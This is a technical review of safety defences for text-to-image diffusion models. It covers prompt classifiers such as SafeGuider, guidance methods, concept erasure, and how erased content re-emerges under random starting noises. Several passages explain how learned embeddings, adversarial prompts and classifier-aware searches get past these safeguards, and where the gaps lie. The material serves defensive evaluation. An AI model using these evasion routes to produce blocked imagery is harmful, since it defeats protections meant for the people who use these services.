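The same thing happens with SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), which steers the noise estimates away from a list of harmful words during generation. The rate for sexual prompts was 3.2% when the list covered only the matching category and 48.8% when it covered all categories. This happens because the directions away from different categories can partly cancel when averaged. For example, if the direction away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction away from hate is (−0.8, 0.6), their average is (0.1, 0.3), which retains only a tenth of the push away from sexual content.

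This cancellation explains SAFREE less well. If the projection is exact, projecting away from a larger subspace removes everything that projecting away from a smaller one inside it would remove, so nothing should cancel. The loss must come from how SAFREE combines the categories or decides what to edit, or from how the image network responds to an encoding with so much removed.

The remedy in *When Safety Collides* picks the one category that best matches the prompt and removes only that. With SLD, it chooses again at each denoising step. In tests with stronger guidance than usual, it reduced SAFREE's rate of harmful pictures from 42.3% to 37.6% on one benchmark, and SLD's from 27.4% to 13.3%. *When Safety Collides* reports little effect on picture quality. SAFREE's FID rose from 45.4 to 48.1 and its CLIP score fell from 30.5 to 30.3, while SLD's scores improved slightly.

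All these tests use typed prompts. A learned vector poses the same problem for SAFREE as for UCE, because SAFREE builds its subspace from real words. The projection doesn't remove any part of the vector's effect that lies outside that subspace.

### Checking the end-of-sequence vector

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the end-of-sequence vector, which summarizes the prompt, as a warning signal. The researchers found that the vectors for harmless and adversarial prompts form clearly separate groups. The separation is greatest for attacks that insert strings of odd symbols and smaller for attacks that replace explicit words with innocent ones.

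SafeGuider feeds the vector to a small three-layer network, which outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. Qi and colleagues trained the network on about 80% of 19,860 prompts, of which 9,275 were harmless. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the image model unchanged. Otherwise, SafeGuider looks for words to remove that will raise the score to 0.8 while keeping the cosine similarity between the new and old end-of-sequence vectors at 0.5 or higher. The user then gets a safe picture related to the request instead of a refusal.

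On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier missed at most 5.48% of the unsafe prompts in any test set, including sets from sources it had not trained on. The highest rate was for sexual prompts from I2P, a collection whose wording often looks innocent. On the same prompts, two other text filters, GuardT2I and NSFW Text Classifier, each missed about 25%, and OpenAI's moderation service missed 91%. SafeGuider also raised few false alarms, flagging 0.15% of the prompts in one harmless set and 0.70% in another. For FLUX.1, which also uses a T5 encoder, Qi and colleagues retrained the classifier for the T5 vectors, and it missed 6.44% of the I2P prompts.

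These percentages measure how many prompts the classifier missed, not how many pictures were unsafe. Even when the classifier catches a prompt and SafeGuider rewrites it, the new picture can still be unsafe. On the I2P prompts, the whole system removed 83.3% of the explicit content that a detector found in the original model's pictures. A service that refused every flagged prompt would be safer, but users would get no picture for those prompts.

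Nearly all of the delay comes from rewriting, which harmless prompts seldom need. Classification added only 0.04 seconds to a generation time of 65 seconds, while the full system added about 12 seconds on average.

Qi and colleagues then tested SafeGuider against attackers who know exactly how it works. On the initial set of adversarial prompts, SafeGuider cut the share that produced unsafe pictures from 87.2% to 0.46%. Adding extra end-of-sequence tokens to the prompts made no difference. Optimising prompts both to evade the classifier and to produce unsafe pictures raised the rate to 1.84% at most. The two aims conflict. When prompts were optimised for evasion alone, 7.3% passed the classifier, but only 13.3% of those produced an unsafe picture.

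The reported percentages fit a set of 218 prompts, which would make 0.46% one prompt and 1.84% four. With counts this small, the true rate for such attacks could be above 4%, though that would still be far below the rate without a defence.

### A raw vector is a different test

SafeGuider's success against typed attacks does not carry over to a vector that someone supplies directly. Whether its classifier can detect such a vector depends on where the vector enters the pipeline.

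If the learned vector enters after the text encoder and leaves the end-of-sequence vector unchanged, SafeGuider gives the altered prompt the same score as the original. Qi and colleagues note that an attacker who alters the encoding itself can get past the classifier, but they set this case aside because no typed prompt would produce such an encoding. That limit is reasonable for a service that accepts only text, but it excludes the case in which a user supplies vectors.

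If the vector enters before the encoder, it changes the end-of-sequence vector, so the classifier might detect it. But the classifier learned from real prompts, and a learned embedding can produce encodings unlike any of them. For example, a classifier that looked for cars could easily miss the car-producing vector, because that vector leaves CLIP's summary closer to the cat prompt.

The image network can also work without the vector that SafeGuider checks, because the padding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds dozens of near-copies of it. Checking one vector is enough for typed text, where the vector and its copies agree, but they may not agree in a raw encoding. A classifier that read all 77 positions would close this particular gap, though it would need training examples with altered vectors and new tests against attackers who know about it.

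Changing the image network's weights is a better defense against raw vectors, because every vector has to act through that network, wherever it enters. This is the main reason to accept some of the damage STEREO does to other prompts. A service that takes only typed text has less reason to accept it, since methods such as DES stop typed attacks about as well and do less damage.

### Typed text, shared files and finished pictures

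Tests of erased models give a rough measure of how much a service gains by accepting only typed text. Against RECE, a learned embedding brought back the object in 58.2% of pictures, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which is limited to real tokens, did so in 7.2%. Against UCE, the rates were 71.2% and 26.8%. The comparison is rough because UnlearnDiffAtk is also a different algorithm, and Lu and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts to save computing time. Against gradient ascent, it did better than the learned embedding, with 6.5% compared with 0.6%. Still, for the methods that merely redirect the model, banning raw vectors removes most of the danger without reducing picture quality.

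The drawback is that users lose textual inversion. A service that wants to keep it could let users learn embeddings only from their own pictures, on the service's computers, or it could screen the files they upload. Nobody can tell from the numbers in a file what pictures the embedding will produce, so screening would have to include generating pictures with the new word in many prompts and checking them. This would catch a vector that forces the same content in every prompt. If a vector forced its content in only 2% of prompts, 100 random test prompts would have an 87% chance of exposing it. If it did so only with one rare phrase, random prompts would almost certainly miss it.

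A checker can examine the finished picture regardless of whether its content came from a typed prompt, a learned embedding or the starting noise. Qi and colleagues tested Safety Checker, which replaces pictures it classifies as unsafe with black ones. Across six sets of sexual prompts, it removed between 54.6% and 81.0% of the explicit content that a separate detector found. For violence and other unsafe themes, it removed between 0% and 15.8%. It also blocked 0.6% and 2.3% of the pictures from two sets of harmless prompts.

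Their other measure makes Safety Checker look worse than it is. They report that 40.3% of the sexual prompts in I2P got past it, but a checker that examines pictures should let a prompt through if the picture is harmless. Without a defence, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced unsafe pictures for only 60.3% of these prompts, so a perfect checker on that model would also let about 40% through. The figures for removed content are fairer, although they treat every disagreement between the checker and the detector as the checker's mistake.

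A service could combine an erased model with a picture checker. If a learned embedding worked 6.3% of the time and the checker missed a fifth of the results, only about 1.3% of attempts would succeed, provided the two failures were independent. They might not be, because someone searching for an embedding could include the checker in the search and favour pictures that the checker misses. The SAGE search sometimes lowered classifier scores in a similar way, by fooling the classifiers. A hosted service could make such a search harder by keeping the checker's weights private, but this isn't possible for a checker that ships with an open model.

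## How can a model be made reliable across starting noises?

To keep a bad starting noise from spoiling a picture, one can start from a better noise or change the model so that the noise matters less. Researchers have tried both with ordinary prompts, where the aim is to draw what the user asked for. Keeping a concept erased requires changing the model, because users will sample their own starting noises.

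### Picking a noise or improving one

The simplest remedy is to generate pictures from several noises and keep the best one. In Bhatnagar's tests, trying 16 noises instead of one nearly doubled the share of prompts with a correct picture. However, each extra noise takes more computation, and the method needs a way to identify the correct picture. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* points out that automatic scores are least reliable for prompts with several objects and attributes, where users most need help.

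Li and colleagues search for reliable seeds once and then reuse them. They generated 30,000 pictures to find the best three seeds for each number of objects. On 600 new prompts, sampling only from those seeds raised the overall share of correct counts from 37.5% to 43.0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and from 34.3% to 40.3% on PixArt-α. The gain is less likely to be luck because it appeared on both models.

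This limits every request for four apples to one of three starting noises. Li and colleagues therefore also used the reliable seeds to make 2,400 training pictures and fine-tuned the model on them, changing only the matrices that produce queries and keys in the attention layers. The fine-tuned model can start from any noise. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it counted correctly in 48.5% of pictures, compared with 41.8% after fine-tuning on pictures from random seeds. When they also corrected the training data, accuracy was 51.3% with reliable seeds and 49.2% with random ones. That gap is small enough to be chance, so correct examples may matter more than the noises they came from.

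Noise optimisation follows a gradient, as SAGE does, but towards a better match between image and prompt. InitNO adjusts the noise before denoising begins. DNO, the method of Tang and colleagues, adjusts it to raise a reward computed from the finished image. A third option is to train a network that improves any starting noise in a single pass. NPNet does this after training on a large set of noise pairs. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* compares all three on SDXL with the GenEval prompts.

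| Method | GenEval score | Two objects | Counting | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 55.9 | 81.1 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| InitNO | 58.5 | 85.1 | 37.8 | 34.7 |
| DNO | 58.4 | 80.8 | 44.1 | 155.5 |
| NPNet | 58.1 | 84.1 | 36.9 | 3.7 |

The overall scores of the three methods are too close to rank, but their running times are very different. SDXL could generate 42 ordinary images in the time DNO takes to generate one, and nine in the time InitNO takes. A fair test would therefore compare DNO with the best of 42 ordinary images and InitNO with the best of nine, but the comparison leaves these baselines out. DNO did not improve results for prompts with two objects, possibly because its reward here was PickScore, a model of people's preferences.

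### The noise projector

Tong and colleagues also train a network, which they call a noise projector, to improve noises. They justify it by the mismatch they see between training and generation, but the method only requires that some noises suit a prompt better than others and that a network can learn to tell which.

Training starts with pictures that SDXL generates from 300 fixed noises. A vision–language model then scores, from 0 to 9, how well each picture shows each meaningful word of its prompt. For "a red cat on a chair", a picture might get 9 for "cat" and 2 for "red". These scores give the next stage more to learn from than a single score for the whole prompt.

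The vision–language model is too large to run throughout the training, so a smaller reward model learns to imitate it. The reward model receives a noise z and the embedding u of one word, but no picture. It outputs a probability p_k for each score k, and the reward is the expected score:

R(z, u) = Σ_k k · p_k(z, u)

If the reward model assigns equal probability to scores of 8 and 4, the reward is their average, 6. Predicting the score is hard because a noise has 65,536 values at SDXL's usual picture size, and the reward model has only 300 noises to learn from. It can probably learn only strong regularities, such as the effect of coarse patterns on the layout.

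The projector itself receives the noise and the encoding of the whole prompt. It outputs two arrays, μ and σ, with the same shape as the noise, and the new noise is

z′ = μ + σ ⊙ z

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, the noise stays as it was. Training adjusts the projector to reduce

w · log(1 + exp(−β · [R(z′) − R(z)])) + τ · penalty

The first term shrinks as the new noise earns a higher reward than the old one. The weight w is 5 when the new noise still has the lowest predicted score and falls to 1 at the highest, so training concentrates on the bad cases. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for each entry is

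½ · (μ² + σ² − 2 log σ − 1)

The penalty is zero for an unchanged entry and 0.005 for an entry with μ = 0.1 and σ = 1. A preliminary training stage uses the same penalty because an untrained projector would output arrays unlike any real noise, and the reward model's predictions for those arrays would be useless.

The penalty is meant to keep the output near Gaussian but does not guarantee it. It is the standard formula for the distance between a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ and the standard bell curve. That fits the preliminary stage, which draws fresh noise after μ and σ are fixed. In the final stage, μ and σ depend on the same z that they modify, so the penalty limits the size of the changes without making the result Gaussian. It also treats every entry separately. Adding 0.1 to all 16,384 entries of one channel incurs the same penalty as adding 0.1 to a random half and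 subtracting it from the rest. The first change moves the channel's average by about 13 standard deviations, while the second hardly moves it. Since coarse patterns affect the picture most, training may favor changes of the first kind.

Tong and colleagues tested five difficult prompts from DrawBench, a public collection, and five written by GPT-4o. They ran each prompt with 150 noises not used in training, and a vision–language model rated from 0 to 99 how well each picture matched its prompt. The average rose from 69.5 to 70.6 on the DrawBench prompts and from 70.8 to 71.5 on the others. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 30, so an average over 750 pictures has a standard error of about 1.1, which is as large as the gains. Two other measures also rose on both sets, so a small real effect is plausible.

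The projector generalises to new noises better than ordinary fine-tuning. A version of SDXL fine-tuned on pictures from the training noises gained 1.9 points on the DrawBench prompts with noises it had seen, but lost 0.4 with new ones. The projector gained 1.6 points with seen noises and 1.1 with new ones. But this test used the prompts the projector had trained on, so it shows reliability across noises only for those prompts.

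Using the projector takes one pass through a fairly small network. Preparing it takes 300 pictures per prompt, plus a score for every word in each picture. Picking the best of four pictures requires three extra pictures per request, so preparing the projector for one prompt takes as many pictures as 100 such requests add. When Tong and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures for a single prompt, they also found less variety with the projector than without it.

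### Starting from a draft picture

*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* presents AnchorSteer, a method that requires no training. It adds a faint draft of the picture to the starting noise, then corrects mistakes as the picture forms.

The draft comes from CLIP. AnchorSteer takes an image and changes its pixels to increase its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The result has roughly the right colours and arrangement but is full of artefacts, so AnchorSteer encodes it as a latent z and refines it with the diffusion model for 400 steps. Each step adds noise ε to the latent, obtains the model's estimate ε̂ of that noise, and corrects the latent by the difference:

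z ← z − η · w(t) · (ε̂ − ε)

Here η is a step size and w(t) a weight that depends on the noise level. If the model consistently mistakes some feature of the draft for noise, the updates remove that feature. AnchorSteer then adds noise to the refined draft z* up to the last step:

x_T = √ᾱ_T · z* + √(1 − ᾱ_T) · ε

The paper concludes that x_T still follows a standard Gaussian, but this cannot be right if the draft has any effect. For a given draft, x_T has mean √ᾱ_T · z* and variance 1 − ᾱ_T, so it is a standard Gaussian only if the draft is blank or ᾱ_T is zero, in which case x_T is just ε. If SDXL's schedule ends where Stable Diffusion's does, √ᾱ_T is 0.068. A draft latent of length 256, about that of a typical SDXL noise, then shifts the starting noise by 17 in a direction where random noise has a standard deviation of 1.

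The paper's supplement contradicts the statement that x_T follows a standard Gaussian whatever the draft, because it attributes AnchorSteer's success to the signal that survives the added noise. On GenEval, pure starting noise scored 59.87, noise with a draft made for a different prompt scored 59.85, and noise with the right draft scored 63.36. If the statement were true, all three would have scored the same.

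The mistake does not count against the method. The individual values in x_T look almost perfectly Gaussian, and real images leave the same kind of shift in the noisiest training inputs, so the network may well handle x_T better than pure noise. But in a flow-matching model that starts from pure noise, none of the draft would remain at the last noising step, so this half of the method would have no effect unless it stopped adding noise slightly earlier. Surprisingly, the wrong draft did no harm, perhaps because the prompt easily overrides a faint layout that doesn't match it.

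The other half of AnchorSteer works during denoising. After each step, it decodes the current estimate of the finished picture, and a vision–language model lists what is missing and what does not belong. The sampler then goes back one noise level and denoises again, with the missing things added to the prompt. On the way back it uses a variant of guidance in which a description n of the unwanted content takes the place of the empty prompt:

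ε̃ = (1 + γ) · ε_θ(x, t, c⁺) − γ · ε_θ(x, t, n)

Here c⁺ is the extended prompt and γ is 1. For "a horse and a giraffe", SDXL drew two giraffes. With the corrections, one giraffe disappeared and a horse took shape during the first eight steps.

On SDXL, the draft alone raises the GenEval score from 55.9 to 60.7, the corrections alone raise it to 59.9, and both together raise it to 63.4. Counting improves most, from 30.3 to 52.5. The corrections have to be frequent. The full method scores only 59.95 when it checks every fifth step, which is no better than the draft alone. HunyuanDiT, a transformer model, improves from 68.3 to 72.5.

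Each picture takes 68.5 seconds instead of 3.7. About 18 ordinary pictures could be made in that time, and again there is no comparison with picking the best of 18. The draft also makes pictures for the same prompt more alike, though the corrections more than offset this. None of these scores directly measures reliability across noises. GenEval uses four pictures per prompt, too few to distinguish a prompt that succeeds with 80% of noises from one that succeeds with nearly all of them.

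### Can inversion show that a concept survives erasure?

A model with an erased concept is reliable if no starting noise a user might draw brings the concept back. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) used diffusion inversion to search for a noise from which such a model reproduces a given picture of the erased concept. They then checked how likely that noise was to be drawn. They argue that if a likely noise exists, the model has not forgotten the concept.

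They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six concepts: churches, parachutes, garbage trucks, tench (a fish), van Gogh's style and nudity, though not every method had a model for every concept. For inversion they used Renoise, which refines each step several times to reduce the usual errors. The erased models reproduced the pictures well. The average PSNR, a logarithmic measure of accuracy, was between 27 and 34 decibels, which is a typical error of 0.045 to 0.02 per value on a scale from 0 to 1.

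To judge how likely a noise is, Rusanovsky and colleagues calculate the negative logarithm of its probability density, which for k = 16,384 values is

NLL(z) = (k/2) · log(2π) + ½ · ‖z‖²

For random noise this comes to about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The noise they found for one church picture scored about 23,050, a little over two standard deviations lower. They then compare the noises for pictures of the erased concept, E, with the noises for ordinary photographs that don't show it, R:

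d = EMD(NLL(E), NLL(N)) / EMD(NLL(R), NLL(N))

N stands for true random noise, and EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how far one set of values must move to match another. A ratio of 1 means the concept's noises are as close to random noise as those of other photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio. The highest that Rusanovsky and colleagues report is 2.49, for parachutes after erasure with ESD, though their detailed results give 2.43. The unerased model already scores 2.17 on the same pictures, so the noises for parachutes were further from random noise than those of other photographs even before erasure, which raised the ratio only slightly.

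NLL(z) varies only with ‖z‖, the length of the noise, so the measure misses spatial patterns, as do SAGE's outlier checks. The ratio can also hide damage to the whole model. After the Scissorhands method erased nudity from a model, the noises for nudity were seven times as far from random noise as before, but those for ordinary photographs were twelve times as far. The ratio was therefore only 0.80, which looks like a failure to erase.

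An accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself show that a model has learned what is in a picture, because inversion can reproduce pictures of things the model never learned. For example, a network that has learned nothing and always estimates the noise as zero would still reconstruct any picture exactly, because each DDIM step would only rescale the array and regeneration would undo the rescaling. This case can be detected from the noise that inversion produces, which is just the picture's latent shrunk to 6.8% of its length, far too short for a random draw.

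The argument therefore rests on the likelihood, which depends only on the noise's length. A model could get this length right using only the typical strengths of coarse and fine patterns in photographs. It would then rescale each pattern by about the right amount, so a photograph of a church would map to noise of ordinary length even if the model had never been trained on images of churches.

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran one useful check. They cut a church picture into patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations too high, and the reconstruction reached only 15 decibels, compared with 26 for the intact picture. Inversion therefore doesn't work equally well on everything. But a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, so the check shows that the test can separate photographs from scrambled images, but not that it can separate learned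 concepts from unlearned ones. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not include the control that would settle the matter, a model trained from the start without any churches. If such a model reproduced churches from equally likely noises, the test would provide no evidence about memory.

Another comparison suggests that erasure methods differ under inversion. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) inverted pictures of an erased concept with ordinary DDIM inversion. The concept survived with ESD, but the results moved away from it with MACE, a more aggressive method. This evidence is limited to a few example pictures, and part of the difference could come from the inversion, because ordinary DDIM inversion makes larger errors than Renoise.

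Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten well-separated noises for each picture they tried, and take this as a sign that erasure is harder than it seems. They searched for different latents that the decoder turns into nearly the same picture, then inverted each one, so much of the variety comes from the autoencoder, which erasure doesn't change. In this test the ratio reached 6.57 for van Gogh's style after ESD, but it was already 4.89 for the unerased model.

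The search also needs a picture of the concept to start from, so whoever runs it already has what the noise would produce.

### Erased concepts under random noise

Komaei Koma and colleagues ran a more practical test, without inversion or search. They generated one picture for each of 200 nudity prompts from a benchmark called Six-CD, using the benchmark's fixed noise. Then they generated 20 more pictures per prompt from random noises, 4,000 in all. They counted a picture as a failure if a classifier gave it a score above 0.5. The re-emergence rate is the share of failures among the new pictures for prompts that had passed with the fixed noise.

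The table covers Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nine defences. All the defences except SAFREE change the model's weights. The CLIP scores come from harmless versions of the prompts, such as "a person".

| Model | Failures with the fixed noise (of 200) | Failures with random noises (of 4,000) | Re-emergence rate | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 169 | 3,408 | 70% | 0.247 |
| FMN | 152 | 3,245 | 55% | 0.240 |
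| SAFREE | 82 | 1,436 | 31% | 0.240 |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% | 0.241 |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% | 0.236 |
| MACE | 61 | 1,235 | 22% | 0.244 |
| RECELER | 39 | 693 | 12% | 0.237 |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% | 0.221 |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% | 0.236 |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% | 0.200 |

The fixed noise gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate. ESD fails for 14.0% of the prompts with the fixed noise and in 12.8% of the pictures with random noises. But passing with one noise doesn't show that a particular prompt is safe. Even the unerased model passes 31 of the 200 prompts with the fixed noise, and it fails on those prompts 70% of the time with random noises.

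A rate of 7% per picture may sound low, but users generate many pictures. If every picture had an independent 7% chance of showing the concept, 20 pictures would show it at least once with probability

1 − 0.93^20 ≈ 77%

At 2% per picture, the probability would be 33%. But prompts differ, so these figures don't hold for each one. If a tenth of the prompts failed 70% of the time and the rest never did, the average would still be 7%, but only about 10% of the prompts would ever show the concept. For a given average, differences between prompts can only lower the share that fail at least once, so 77% is an upper limit for a typical set of prompts. The differences in this test are large. The counts imply that the 28 prompts on which ESD failed with the fixed noise also failed in about half of their new pictures.

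SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the concept, has the lowest rate in the table. However, its CLIP score falls from 0.247 to 0.200, a large drop on that scale, and its FID worsens from 17.8 to 23.0.

### Training on the noises that still fail

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the re-emergence of erased concepts to how erasure methods choose their training noises. Many of these methods generate pictures of the concept from random noises, then adjust the model's weights to suppress it. After a while most noises no longer produce the concept, so most updates use noises that are already safe. Training for longer is a poor solution because every update can damage other concepts.

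They therefore weight each noise by how strongly it still produces the concept. At every update, the current model generates pictures from 20 random noises, and a classifier gives picture i a score A_i between 0 and 1. The weight of its noise is

w_i = A_i / (Ā + γ)

where Ā is the average of the 20 scores and γ = 0.0001 prevents a division by zero once the concept has almost gone. If one picture scores 0.9, another 0.5 and the other 18 score 0.02 each, the average is 0.088 and the weights are about 10.2, 5.7 and 0.2. Only the four noises with the highest weights go into the update. The erasure method's own loss stays the same. In effect, the model trains on noises drawn from

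U(z | c) ∝ N(z; 0, I) · A(z, c)

which is the ordinary Gaussian N tilted towards the noises that still fail for prompt c.

The weights came from NudeNet, and the tests used a different classifier, Open-NSFW2, so that the model would not be rewarded for fooling one classifier. Five people also labelled 2,000 pictures per model, generated from 100 of the prompts. The table shows each result before and after reweighting.

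| Method | Re-emergence rate | Failures with random noises, by classifier | Failures, by people | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7% → 2% | 12.8% → 5.0% | 24.0% → 2.8% | 4 h 28 min → 7 h 32 min |
| ACE | 4% → 0.5% | 12.3% → 1.5% | 24.6% → 1.2% | 4 h 40 min → 7 h 20 min |
| EAP | 25% → 10% | 28.6% → 16.0% | 37.0% → 18.6% | 3 h 22 min → 4 h 15 min |
| RECELER | 12% → 6% | 17.3% → 8.2% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 4 h 32 min → 7 h 00 min |

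Each model's re-emergence rate covers only the prompts that model passed with the fixed noise. Reweighted ESD passed 189 prompts and ordinary ESD passed 172, so reweighted ESD's 2% rate probably includes some harder prompts and may understate the improvement.

Human ratings matched the classifier's results on the direction of every change, but the failure rates differed. People found failures in 21.8% of the pictures from reweighted RECELER, while the classifier's rate on the full set of prompts was 8.2%. Reweighting removed a third of RECELER's failures by the human count, compared with half by the classifier's.

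The improvement comes with little loss of picture quality. ACE's CLIP score rises from 0.236 to 0.243, while its FID worsens slightly, from 18.5 to 19.0. Reweighted ACE therefore beats SalUn on both re-emergence and CLIP score. EAP's CLIP score falls by less than 0.002. Training takes longer because each update requires generating 20 candidate pictures, but a developer only has to do this training once.

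The size of the pool matters less than the weights. When the method drew only four noises per update and kept all four, it could only reweight them, yet ACE's failures fell from 491 to 95. With the default of 20 candidates, they fell to 60. The method also helps with a weaker classifier. When Komaei Koma and colleagues added enough noise to the pictures to lower NudeNet's average confidence from 0.77 to 0.25, ESD's failures still fell from 510 to 308.

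The gains from reweighting are smaller on newer models. On Stable Diffusion 3, with an erasure method called DUO, reweighting cut failures with random noises from 1,245 to 938 of 4,000 (31% to 23%). On FLUX.1, with EraseAnything, it cut them from 1,002 to 703 (25% to 18%), compared with 39% for FLUX.1 without erasure. These are overall failure rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the re-emergence rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Reweighting removed 25% and 30% of the failures on the newer models, and between 44% and 88% on the old one. The erasure methods also differ, so the models may not be the reason for the smaller gains.

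Reweighting had little room to improve the erasure of simple objects. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, including churches and parachutes, and tested each with 500 random noises. With each of the four erasure methods, a classifier recognised the erased object in at most 1.2% of pictures on average. Reweighting left these rates between 0.7% and 1.3%, but it helped the models keep generating other objects. With RECELER, recognition of the nine remaining kinds rose from 72.5% to 79.9%.

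Reweighting also helped against adversarial prompts that people could type, though not always enough. It cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 76.4% to 23.3%, but Ring-A-Bell's only from 45.7% to 35.6%. Komaei Koma and colleagues did not test learned embeddings.

Testing a prompt with 20 starting noises can't rule out rare failures. If the prompt passes with all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit below 1%, a tester would need about 300 noises per prompt with no failures.
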